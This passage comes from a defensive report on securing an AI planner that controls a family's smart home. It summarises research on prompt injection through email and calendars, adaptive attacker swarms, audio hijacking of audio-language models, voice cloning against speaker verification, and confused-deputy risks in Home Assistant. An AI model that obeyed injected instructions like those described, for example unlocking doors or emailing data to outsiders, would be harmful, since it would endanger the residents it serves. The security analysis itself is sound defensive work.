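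The best defence in that study was a set of rules and instructions that another model repeatedly revised after failures. It reduced the figure for memory poisoning to 13.9% according to the paper's table, or 6.7% according to its text. But a defence can block attacks by blocking nearly everything. When the researchers used a different model to make the revisions, the agent completed only 7.2% of its tasks under attack, down from 57.8% without the defence.

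Nassi and colleagues propose the simpler protection of stopping the assistant from saving anything to memory after it uses a tool that brings in outside data. In the example house, an adult could then teach the planner a new preference only in a conversation where the planner has read no email. The adults should also be able to read and delete every saved note.

### Classifiers

An injection classifier is a program, often a small language model, that estimates whether a text contains an attack. A household's software could run one on each email before the planner reads it. The planner needs no changes, and ordinary use is unaffected unless the classifier blocks a harmless message.

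Classifiers learn from known attacks, so they may miss new ones that look different. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that those that did well on one set of tests often did poorly on another. Narisetty and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a detector called Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of the attacks in a different set. When researchers made a trivial change to the attacks, it missed all of them. Many classifiers are also language models themselves, so an attacker can try to manipulate the classifier as well as the planner.

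*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining several detectors that work in different ways, because an attacker would have to evade all of them at once. This should be harder than evading a better version of one detector. The combined detectors still have some chance of missing each attack, and the consequence of a miss depends on what the planner can do. It may be a false summary if the planner only summarises mail, or an open front door if the planner can operate the lock.

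### Models trained to resist

A developer can also train the model to carry on with the user's task when it encounters injected instructions, using examples that pair such instructions with the correct response. In the results originally reported for two methods of this kind, StruQ and SecAlign, attack success rates were close to zero. Narisetty and colleagues summarise later tests in which attackers optimised their text against each method. On one set of tasks, these attacks succeeded nearly every time against StruQ and 88% of the time against SecAlign.

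Recent commercial models resist attacks better, but attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a programming assistant. An attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A family would probably never notice a hundred invitations over a year, particularly if most went to a spam folder that the planner could still read.

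The model the household actually uses must also have had this training. If the example house switches from a well-defended cloud model to a small local one, it loses whatever resistance the larger model had, while the email and the lock stay connected.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

The low attack success rates that developers first report usually come from static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to change the next. Two studies published in 2025 tested defences against adaptive attacks. Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

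Studies from 2026 reached similar conclusions. *PIArena* found that adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against nearly all defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts, across nine defence set-ups, to get a model to reveal secrets it had been given. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail used ordinary code to check each answer before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

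That result is encouraging, but it doesn't apply directly to unlocking a front door. Code can search for a known secret, but the unlock command is identical whether a resident or a stranger caused it, so checking the command alone can't reveal which one it was.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the newest and most demanding test. In each of its 100 scenarios, a model works through a task with its tools, and the last tool result contains injected text. The tools include lights, thermostats, cameras and appliances. The attacker wants one particular tool call unrelated to the user's task. For example, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model record a set of health readings. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool the attacker wants with almost exactly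 the values the attacker wants.

The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 texts, for a total of up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents receive a score for every attempt, post notes for their teammates and can look up the best attempts so far. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

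| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The strength of the attacker mattered greatly. When the agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios within 150 attempts. A model that looks secure against this year's attackers may therefore look much weaker next year, even if nobody changes it. Kurakin and colleagues also report that attacks that people wrote for a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time when reused against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Resisting reused attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an automated attacker that adapts.

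The results in the table may not predict what would happen in a home. The researchers switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside its models. In a separate test with those safeguards on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts in each. The researchers also chose harmless goals for the attacker, to measure whether a model follows injected instructions at all. A model might refuse to open a door at night because it recognises the danger, but it might treat switching off a boiler as an ordinary request. The attacker also received a score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing a family would not get.

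The last difference protects a household less than it seems to, because an attacker can practise on their own account with the same assistant, then send the family only the text that worked. The last three models in the table are open-weight, so an attacker can download them and practise where no provider will notice. The mini-PC would probably need a much smaller model. Running a model at home keeps the family's data private but doesn't make the model harder to fool.

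### Separating planning from reading

If a model can't reliably ignore a stranger's instructions, a designer can keep those instructions away from the model that chooses the actions. In Simon Willison's dual-model pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the email or web page and can summarise it or extract a fact, but has no tools. The privileged model can have other software show the user the summary without reading the summary itself.

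CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this pattern into a working system. It adds persistent labels on every piece of data and a check before every tool call. Suppose an adult in the example house says, "Read my calendar, then set the heating to 20 degrees for when I get home tomorrow." The steps below apply the descriptions in *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) to the house.

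1. The privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools. It does not receive the calendar.
2. It writes a short program with three instructions: fetch tomorrow's entries, find the time the adult gets home, and set the heating to 20 degrees from that time.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first instruction and gets the entries. One is a stranger's invitation with an instruction to unlock the front door. The interpreter labels the entries with their source and with who may read them.
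4. The interpreter gives the entries to the quarantined model and asks for a time. The model reads the stranger's text along with everything else and answers "18:00". The interpreter gives this answer the same labels, because it came from the calendar.
5. Before the interpreter changes the heating, it runs a policy check on the tool, the values and their labels. The family's policy might let calendar data set a heating time between 05:00 and 23:00.
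6. The policy allows the call, and the interpreter sets the thermostat.

The stranger's instruction has no effect on the door, because the program has no step that uses the lock and the quarantined model can't add one. The stranger might still change the answer from 18:00 to 05:00, so that the family heats an empty house all day. CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than it protects the values inside them, which is why it needs the labels and the policy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of injected text that replaces a message's destination address. The policy can block the sending of private data to an address that came from an untrusted source.

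An outsider's text can also influence a decision that the program already contains. If the adult says, "If I'm away tomorrow, turn the heating down," a false calendar entry about a trip could cause the system to turn it down. The problem is more serious with "Unlock the door when the plumber is due," because the plan now includes the lock and the calendar determines when the door is unlocked.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No attack of the kind that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL's models had to process almost three times as much text, which would mean higher bills from a cloud provider or longer waits on a mini-PC. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and office work, so the drop in completed tasks could be larger or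 smaller in a home.

The design is a poor fit for requests such as "Do what the boiler engineer asks in the email", because the system can't write a complete program until something has read the email. It can ask the adult to approve the resulting action, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that people tire of approving things and that an attacker can try to mislead them. They say the deepest open problem in the field is which of these tasks can be made secure.

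CaMeL also does not try to stop injected text from producing a false summary. If a stranger's email manipulates the quarantined model, the planner can read out "The school is closed tomorrow" without any tool call going wrong. The labels can also be wrong, because text that an adult pastes into a request counts as trusted even if a stranger wrote it. The CaMeL paper shows that an attacker can learn private information indirectly, for example by causing an error that depends on the data.

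Protection can be lost when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a malicious instruction. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as the colleague.

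Here, as in the calendar attacks, one agent's output became another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The separate channels reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

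These figures come from static tests, the same kind that once made classifiers and trained models look secure. A check in ordinary code should be harder to defeat than a model's judgement, because persuasive wording has no effect on it. But Narisetty and colleagues note that nobody has evaluated CaMeL and similar systems with a standard, independent set of adaptive tests.

The researchers first tested Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes and updates, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that sells security tools based on this approach, and they acknowledge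 that their attack may have been weak.

In the calendar and email tasks, the small model ignored every injected instruction even without a defence, apparently because the sampled tasks mostly asked it to read and summarise. This does not establish that a family can safely ask a local model about tomorrow's appointments. The victim in the boiler attack also asked only about upcoming events, and Gemini acted on the injected instruction afterwards.

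### Keeping three capabilities apart

Few families could install something like CaMeL, but they can apply a simpler rule: one session should not combine untrusted content, private data and consequential actions. A session means one conversation, including everything in its context and every tool it can use. The rule limits what an attacker gains when an injection succeeds.

Removing any one of the three blocks the typical theft of information. Without untrusted content, an outsider can't give the planner instructions; without private data, the planner has nothing to reveal; and without the ability to act, it can't send the data anywhere. Opening a web link must count as an action, because Nassi and colleagues got meeting titles out of Gemini by making it open an address that contained them.

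The rule is too weak for a lock because it lets a session read web pages and control the front door as long as the session contains no private data. A malicious page could still get the door opened. Narisetty and colleagues describe a stricter principle, adapted for AI agents from Biba's 1977 work on computer security, in which a model that has read untrusted data may no longer approve important actions. The family should follow this principle for the front door and the boiler switch, and keep outsiders' text out of any session that controls them. Separating email and the calendar from those devices keeps out most of this text, although device names and readings can carry hostile text too.

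The rule prevents the planner from doing some of the things that made it attractive. "Read my calendar, then set the heating" combines all three capabilities. Under the rule, the adult asks a reading session when tomorrow's last meeting ends, hears "half past five", and tells a separate control session to heat the house from six. This takes one more sentence and gives the adult a chance to notice an absurd answer. But because someone has to be there to ask, the planner can't warm the house by itself when a meeting moves, or turn on the porch light when a guest emails to say she will be late.

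The family can recover part of this with a fixed rule. An ordinary program could set the heating using only the start and end times of calendar entries that the adults created. It passes on no titles or descriptions, so a stranger has nowhere to write an instruction.

The two sessions must also not share a conversation history or saved memory, because text from an email can move between them that way. The control session must have no tool for reading mail, and the reading session must have no tool for controlling devices. Telling the model not to use a tool is not enough, because the model still decides whether to use it, and the attacker is trying to manipulate the model.

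## Voices, sounds, images and the people in the home

The wrong voice can still open a door even if a family keeps every email away from the planner's controls. Anyone in the hall can say "unlock the front door", and so can a character on television. At the room boundary, the system must determine whether the speech was a command, who gave it, and whether that person may give it.

The system needs to determine whether speech is addressed to it, who is speaking, and whether that person is allowed to give the command. A correct answer to one question doesn't settle the others. If an adult in the hall tells a friend on the phone, "Just unlock the door when he gets there," she is allowed to unlock it and a good system might recognise her voice, but she isn't talking to the planner. If the child says "open the front door" at eleven at night, that is a command and the system may identify the child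 reliably, but the door should stay shut. The example house uses a wake word to determine whether speech is addressed to the system. It has no way to check who is speaking or whether they have permission, because the planner receives the transcript without the voice.

### Telling a command from everything else

A wake word is a crude answer to the first question, because the system treats whatever follows it as a command. Software between the microphone and the speech recogniser can also help. According to the survey *Voice Agents* (2026), echo cancellation reduces the assistant's own voice in the recording, and a detector tuned to one speaker helps separate a deliberate interruption from playback or background talk. A mistake by this software can change the exchange before the recogniser has produced a word.

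A model that takes in video and sound could in principle do better, because it could detect that the adult is holding a phone. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a small test of this idea. Two researchers acted out scripted scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Of the 17 video clips, seven contained speech meant for someone else, three contained an apparent command from a television or screen, four concerned health alerts, one showed occupants in conflict, and two contained plain commands to the assistant.

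Each clip came with a proposed action, such as turning off a light or raising an emergency alert. The system had to carry out the action, block it or ask the user. Fourteen clips called for no action. The other three were the two plain commands and a real fall. The researchers paired the fall with a clip of someone in a yoga pose.

The researchers simulated conventional detectors instead of running them, noting what a wake-word, body-pose or text detector would do with each clip. Every scene contained something for such a detector to react to, so the simulated detectors acted every time. The researchers did run the models, in nine configurations.

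| Configuration | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conventional detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model, three versions of the prompt | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Vote among three runs | 1 | 0 |
| Models with specialist roles | 0 | 0 |
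| A judge model choosing between two others | 1 | 1 |

The specialist models had the highest accuracy of the nine, 82%, because they blocked all 17 clips and "do nothing" was the right answer to 14 of them. A smart speaker that was switched off would get the same score. Accuracy combines acting wrongly with wrongly doing nothing, two mistakes that matter very differently to a family, and weights them by how many scenes of each kind the researchers wrote. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the two columns separately.

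All nine configurations missed the fall. The audio-visual model usually asked the user what to do, which the scoring counts as not acting. Asking may be a sensible response to a possible fall if the system then raises the alarm when nobody answers, but the test didn't include that second step. The model's questions also seem more random than cautious, since its decision changed on 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated one version with five random seeds.

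Transcripts made the vision model less safe, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to transcription errors. Such errors are common when someone speaks from across a room. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average word error rate of current speech recognisers rose from 4.4% for speech close to the microphone to 41.3% for distant speech in heavy noise. A voice satellite at the far end of a kitchen with the extractor fan running may have an error rate closer to 41.3% than to 4.4%.

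Seventeen clips can show that a failure happens, but they give little indication of how often. The researchers chose the clips to cover known failures, so they are not a random sample of household scenes. Even if they were, a model with no wrong actions on the 14 no-action clips could still act wrongly in up to 19% of scenes that call for no action, at 95% confidence. A model that completed none of the three required actions could have a true completion rate as high as 63%. The nine misses of the fall all came from attempts at the same clip.

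Zhang and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector, choosing for each clip between the simulated detectors and the vision model, would get 16 of 17 right. This number means very little because a perfect selector needs the correct answers in advance. With those answers, it could get all 17 right by choosing between a program that always acts and one that never does. Their practical suggestion is more useful. They propose that a sensitive fall sensor raise the alarm and a model filter out false ones. But a model that mistakes a real fall for yoga would then cancel the alarm. It would be safer to let the model delay the alarm to ask a question, but never cancel it.

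This vision model needs about 60 GB of graphics memory, far more than the example house's mini-PC is likely to have. The alternative is to send the camera's pictures to a cloud provider. Giving the model 64 or more frames per clip didn't help. It still missed the actions it should have taken, and it began to act on a clip that it had previously blocked.

### Sounds and pictures made to deceive

An attacker can create the same confusion on purpose, most easily by speaking. Someone outside an open window can talk to a voice satellite without any technical skill. If a model interprets the camera's images, a written sign held up to the camera can work like a malicious email, because its words enter the model's context.

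Speech can also make a model report events that never happened. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) edited recordings to include artificial speech describing imaginary events, and also asked leading questions about sounds that were absent. The attacks succeeded against Audio Flamingo 3 in 95% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 80%. If the family had a routine that ran when a model detected breaking glass, speech in a radio play might trigger it.

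Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented an attack called AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attack targets audio-language models, which process sound directly instead of reading a transcript. The attacker alters an ordinary recording, such as a piece of music, so that the model's reply begins with words the attacker has chosen. The model then carries on as if the user had asked for what those words describe. To a person, the altered recording sounds as if it was made in a slightly echoing room.

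The attacker needs the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) and a way to get the altered recording to the model, but doesn't need to know what the user will ask. Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models, and average success rates across six kinds of misbehaviour ran from 79% to 96%. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to hijack. Three of the 13 could use tools, and the recordings made them run web searches, download files, and email the user's calendar to an outsider. One of the three, Voxtral-Mini, often prompted for confirmation before sending the email, which reduced that attack's success rate to 59%.

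The researchers then sent recordings that had worked on their own copies to three commercial agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use 58%, 65% and 41% of the time. All three agents are closely related to models that anyone can download. The results are therefore weak evidence about Gemini for Home, because Google has not published Gemini's weights.

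The paper reports no test in which recordings were played aloud and picked up by a microphone. Chen and colleagues gave the recordings to the models as data, and they leave real devices and complete products to future work. An article in Futurism opens with a background video taking over a smart speaker, a scenario the experiments did not test. The article also reports Microsoft's reply that the study tested direct interactions with the model, whereas developers can add further layers of protection.

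Other attacks have worked when played through a loudspeaker in a room. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports success rates of 30% to 70% at three metres, with no attempt to disguise the sound. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), altered speech that was played aloud and re-recorded by phones raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from 7% to 78%. However, the phones faced the loudspeaker, and errors like these garble a command without replacing it with one the attacker chose. A hidden command that works across a living room is plausible, but none of these experiments has shown one.

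In the example house, a speech-to-text program handles the satellite's recordings, so AudioHijack in its published form has no audio-language model to attack. That would change if the family used such a model to summarise voice messages. Like other outside content, those messages would belong in a session without access to the lock.

The family couldn't rely on the model to detect these attacks. Warning it about them in its instructions barely reduced the success of most of them, and asking it to check its own replies caught only 28%. A detector that measured the model's attention to the recording caught 93%, but only 69% once the attacker adapted. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which a household has only if the model is local.

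### What a voice can prove

A speaker-recognition system turns a few recordings of each resident into a numerical voiceprint. It compares new speech with the stored voiceprints and accepts a match if the similarity passes a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more residents. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal.

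Speaker identification works well for telling members of a small household apart. *HyVox* (2026), a design for low-power devices, identified the speaker correctly 99.6% of the time with two members and 96.6% with eight. At twenty requests a day, a two-member household would get a wrong name about once every twelve days, which is tolerable for choosing a playlist.

Recognising that a speaker is not a household member is harder, and this matters when the cleaner speaks. The system mistook guests for members more often with each member added. With a threshold chosen for two members, it made this error for 32.1% of guests once the household had twenty. The family is much smaller, but it should still choose a new threshold whenever it adds a voice.

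Speaker verification will probably work worst for the child. In *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification* (2025), a system trained on adults had an equal error rate of 0.8% for adults, 6.15% for the oldest children and 30.65% for the youngest. It would reject almost a third of genuine attempts by a child in the youngest group. A system trained on children did better with them (8.9% for the youngest) but worse with adults. Children's voices also change as they grow (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, 2025), so the parents would have to record the child again from time to time.

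All these figures are for people who aren't trying to imitate someone else. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained three voice-cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set their speaker-recognition system to accept an ordinary impostor only 0.01% of the time, but it accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones from the three programs. The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the researchers trained the system themselves from a published design, so these rates don't describe any particular product. They do show that a household can infer almost nothing about clones from a very low error rate against ordinary impostors. A former partner with years of voice messages has far more than 20 minutes of speech to train a cloning program on.

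Software that detects cloned speech, like the classifiers that look for malicious emails, does worse on attacks unlike those in its training data. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the cloning programs it was trained on and 24.84% on speech from eight other programs. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the error also ranged from about 1% to 24%, depending on the cloning method.

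Asking the planner's own model to recognise the voice does not solve the problem. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026), in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, gave two audio-language models a pair of recordings and asked whether the second recording was of the same speaker, a different speaker or a synthetic voice. Without special training, the models were right 28% and 44% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Training raised both to about 85%, which still leaves about one answer in seven wrong.

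A speaker with several microphones can also check whether a sound came from a mouth or a loudspeaker. The system in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) wrongly accepted 13 of 22,539 fake samples and rejected 40 of 10,241 real ones. The researchers collected these recordings themselves, and error rates may be higher in an ordinary home. If the check worked as well there, it could be more useful to the family than a voiceprint, since it should block speech from the television as well as a cloned voice played from a phone.

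The home agent *Homebot* (2026) treats a voice match as a "lightweight member signal" and uses it to separate shared information from each member's own. A voice match should not be relied on for much more than this, and even this use needs care, because a system that mistakes the cleaner for one of the adults may read her that adult's appointments. A spoken command to unlock the door should be treated as a request that a resident confirms in some other way, for example on a phone with a PIN. A voiceprint cannot show whether the speaker is allowed to open the door, or whether someone next to her is telling her what to say.

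### Children, cleaners and people who have moved out

For the third question, the adults need to set rules in advance that suit people who are in the house legitimately. The child should be able to switch on lights and call for help without passing a voice test that often fails for children. So should anyone else whose voice the system doesn't recognise, because a visitor may be the one who finds somebody on the floor. The door must always open by hand from the inside.

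The cleaner needs to get in one morning a week. A door code that works only during those hours is better for this than a voiceprint, and it doesn't require her to leave a copy of her voice with her employers. A camera may also film her at work, and the fallback may send her conversation to a cloud provider. She is in a weak position to object, so the family should tell her where the microphones and cameras are and switch off any they don't need while she is there.

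Households can easily forget to remove a former resident's access because nothing stops working when the person leaves. A lodger who has moved out may still have a door code, a phone signed in to the hub and access to the family calendar, which lets him write into the planner's context from anywhere.

### When the threat is a partner

*"A Stalker's Paradise"* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) examines how abusive partners use technology, drawing on 89 participants who were survivors or professionals working with them. Many of the attacks took no technical skill. The paper describes a "UI-bound adversary", someone who has a valid login and does harm through the ordinary buttons and menus. Injection defences and voiceprints don't stop such a person, because they are an authorised user.

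Bowles (2018), in the New York Times article *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, collected accounts of abuse through smart-home devices. One woman's air conditioner switched itself off, another's front-door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Interviews like these show what abusers do with the devices but can't show how common the abuse is.

A planner makes some of this easier. Without one, a man who wants to know when his partner came home last week has to search through camera recordings. If a planner can read the camera's history, he can ask it in one sentence, and a daily summary may include the answer without his asking. He can also turn the heating off at night and blame the planner, because everyone in the house knows that it sometimes misinterprets requests. A log that lists only the planner as the cause will support his story.

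A single "owner" account makes the problem worse. It usually belongs to whoever installed the system, and it can add and remove people, watch the cameras and read the history. If the abuser holds it, the other adult can't shut him out, and he may keep control after moving out. If the two adults share one login, the log can't show which of them did what. The table of boundaries treats "the household" as one party that controls its side, but if either adult is afraid of the other, there is also a trust boundary between them.

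### Permissions, logs and removal

Each person therefore needs a separate account, with permissions for actions rather than whole devices. He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things*, surveyed 425 people and found that they wanted very different rules for different functions of the same device, and for different people. Some of the rules depended on the time of day or on where somebody was. For a lock, this means that locking, unlocking, creating codes and reading the history are four permissions. The example house might start with these:

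| Person | May do | May not do | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adult | Operate all devices, see everyone who has access | Read the other's messages, view indoor recordings secretly, remove the other adult alone | When that adult moves out |
| Child | Use lights, change the heating within limits, lock the door, call for help | Unlock the door through the planner, view the camera, buy things | The parents review the limits each year |
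| Cleaner | Use lights, open the door with a code in working hours | Ask about messages, calendars or who is at home | When the job ends |
| Unrecognised voice | Use lights, call for help | Anything else | Not applicable |

These rules belong in the policy check, but they have drawbacks. If neither adult can remove the other, a couple that separates may reach a deadlock, and the product would need an outside procedure to resolve it, such as checking proof of who lives at the address. An emergency reset button on the hub would help a resident whose partner has left, but a partner who is still in the house, or a burglar, could use it too.

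A useful log records which account or satellite a request came from, what the planner did and whether the fallback was active. Both adults should be able to read it, and neither should be able to delete entries. But a complete log also shows everyone's movements, which is information a controlling partner would want. The family can reduce this problem by keeping two records. One records when someone adds an account, changes permissions, or views the camera or door history, and should last for months. The other covers daily life, such as door and motion sensor activity, and can expire after a few days.

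Removing someone takes more than deleting an account. For the lodger, the family would have to go through the following:

- accounts on the hub and with each device maker, and the phones signed in to them
- door codes, the Wi-Fi password and any keys that let programs into the hub
- shared calendars and mailboxes that the planner reads
- stored voiceprints, saved notes in the planner's memory, and scripts he wrote

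The family can do all this in one evening if they are removing the lodger's or a former cleaner's access. With an abusive partner, the order and timing matter, because he will see that he has lost access. Experts told Bowles that disabling a device can provoke further violence. The resident may also want to save the log first, as evidence. She should make the plan with a domestic-abuse service, on a device and account that he has never been able to use. She should not ask the planner for advice, because he may be able to read the conversation.

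## From the planner's decision to a device's action

The family's rules about what the adults, the child and the cleaner may do take effect only when software enforces them. The software should do this at the action boundary, where a tool call becomes a command to a device.

### Who checks a tool call

Suppose the model writes a call to unlock the front door. Several programs handle the call before the bolt moves, and each checks something different.

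1. The planner's software checks that it offered the model a tool of that name.
2. The hub checks the values against the form that the tool declares.
3. If the planner uses the hub's built-in interface, the hub also checks that the family has made the lock available to it.
4. The message broker checks the hub's login and forwards the command.
5. The lock runs its motor.

A call can pass every one of these checks even when no resident wants the door open. Home Assistant's developer documentation lists the information that travels with a call: the software that runs the model, a record of the request, the language, the assistant's name and the device where the conversation began. The list doesn't include whether the conversation contains a stranger's email, so the planner's software has to supply that information to any check that requires it.

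Tools also carry labels that mark them as, for example, read-only or able to change or remove something. By default, a tool without labels counts as able to do damage and to reach outside the hub. But the labels are mainly advice to the model about when to use a tool, so the model can still call a tool labelled as destructive by mistake.

The tool's name is also a poor guide to what a call will do. On the built-in interface, the hub instructs the model to lock a door with the general "turn on" tool and unlock it with "turn off", the same tool that switches off lamps. A check therefore has to look at which device the call targets.

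### Three routes into the hub

The planner's authority depends heavily on how it connects to the hub. Home Assistant based its built-in interface for language models on the commands of its older voice assistant, because this was the smallest interface it had. Through it, the model can operate and ask about devices but can't do administrative work, such as managing devices or writing automations. The model can reach only the entities that the household exposes. An entity is a single thing that the hub can read or control, so a lock with a battery gauge may appear as two entities.

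Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* says the exposure setting exists to prevent people from accidentally operating a lock or garage door by voice. As Home Assistant suggests, a household can expose the sensor that shows whether the door is closed but not the lock. The planner could then answer "Is the front door shut?" but could not open it.

Sources disagree about what the hub exposes by default. According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, it exposes nothing until the user chooses to. But one user complains in the forum thread *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?* that the hub automatically exposes every entity of each new device. Another, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, found that one of his door locks was exposed by default and the other was not. Nobody has verified these reports, and they may reflect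 older versions or particular settings. The family should check the list of exposed entities after adding any device.

The second route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lets an outside AI application such as Claude use the hub's tools. Home Assistant's 2025 documentation, *Model Context Protocol Server*, describes access only to exposed entities, through the built-in interface. The current version of Home Assistant offers two sets of tools. "Device control" is still limited to exposed entities, but "Home Assistant" can read every entity, the logs and the history, and can perform any action the hub offers. The server's main address provides both sets by default, along with any that other software adds later.

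The family can restrict the main address to "Device control" or make it read-only. But each set also has its own address, and the read-only setting doesn't apply to those. If an adult turns on read-only and then gives an application the separate "Device control" address, the application can still operate devices.

The third route is the general programming interface, which other software uses to control the hub. To use it, a program needs an access token, a long string of characters that works like a password. Long-lived tokens last ten years, according to Home Assistant's *Authentication API*. The request that creates a long-lived token can set its name, icon and lifespan, but not which devices it may control.

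According to Home Assistant's *REST API*, a program with a token can call any service the hub has, read the history of any entity, fetch a picture from the camera, read calendar entries and send messages to the broker. It can also overwrite the hub's recorded state for a device without contacting the device. A planner with such a token could therefore make the hub show the front door as locked while the door is open.

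| Route | What the planner can do | Account required | How the family can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in interface, "Device control" | Read and operate exposed entities; run exposed scripts | No separate login | Shorten the list of exposed entities and scripts |
| MCP server, main address with default settings | Read everything; perform any action | Administrator | Offer only "Device control", or make the address read-only |
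| General interface with a long-lived token | Call services, read history and camera images, send broker messages, overwrite recorded states | The account that created the token | Revoke the token; a non-administrator account removes only administrative powers |

Home Assistant can't yet limit the planner's user account to chosen devices, such as the lights and the thermostat. Its *User permissions* (2019) introduced accounts without administrative rights, but those accounts could still reach every entity, and the developers had not finished checking that every part of the software respected the limits. Home Assistant's current *Permissions* page describes rights for individual entities as an experimental feature that is "not enabled or enforced yet". The hub does enforce some administrative limits. For example, only an administrator can reload the software that connects a device, according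 to *Reload config entry*.

Developers who build on the hub run into the same gap. Selora AI, which makes an assistant for Home Assistant, says in a planning note that its product refuses to open locks for anyone because it considers the command unsafe for every user. The company proposes different rights for parents and children, but says Home Assistant alone can't provide them. The family therefore has to put its rules about who may do what in a separate policy check.

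### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The stranger who sends the family an invitation can't log in to the hub, but the planner can. If the invitation leads the planner to ask the hub to open the front door, the hub checks whether the planner may operate the lock, not whether the stranger may. The planner has that permission, so the stranger can get the door opened without stealing a password or breaking any software.

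No attacker is necessary. The child may not unlock the door, but the planner may, so the child can ask the planner.

Requiring an administrator account for the MCP server limits who can connect an AI application, but it does not help here. Once one of the adults has connected the application, it acts with that adult's authority, no matter who wrote the text it is reading.

One remedy is to leave the lock off the list of exposed entities, so that the planner has no authority over it. The other is to run each call with the permissions of the person who made the request, so that the child's request has only the child's permissions. In the example house, this works for requests from a signed-in phone but not for requests from the satellite in the hall, which identify only the satellite. If a conversation contains a stranger's text, the planner must also lose its authority over the door, under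 the stricter principle adapted from Biba.

### Sorting devices by the harm they can do

The family can't set a careful policy for every device, so it needs to decide which actions need one. It can consider whether it can reverse the result, how quickly harm follows, and how the action affects people. The table lists actions rather than devices because locking and unlocking the same door carry very different risks.

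| Action | Can the family reverse the result? | Speed of harm | Effect on people | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch lights | Yes, at once | Seconds | A fall, if someone is on the stairs | Anyone |
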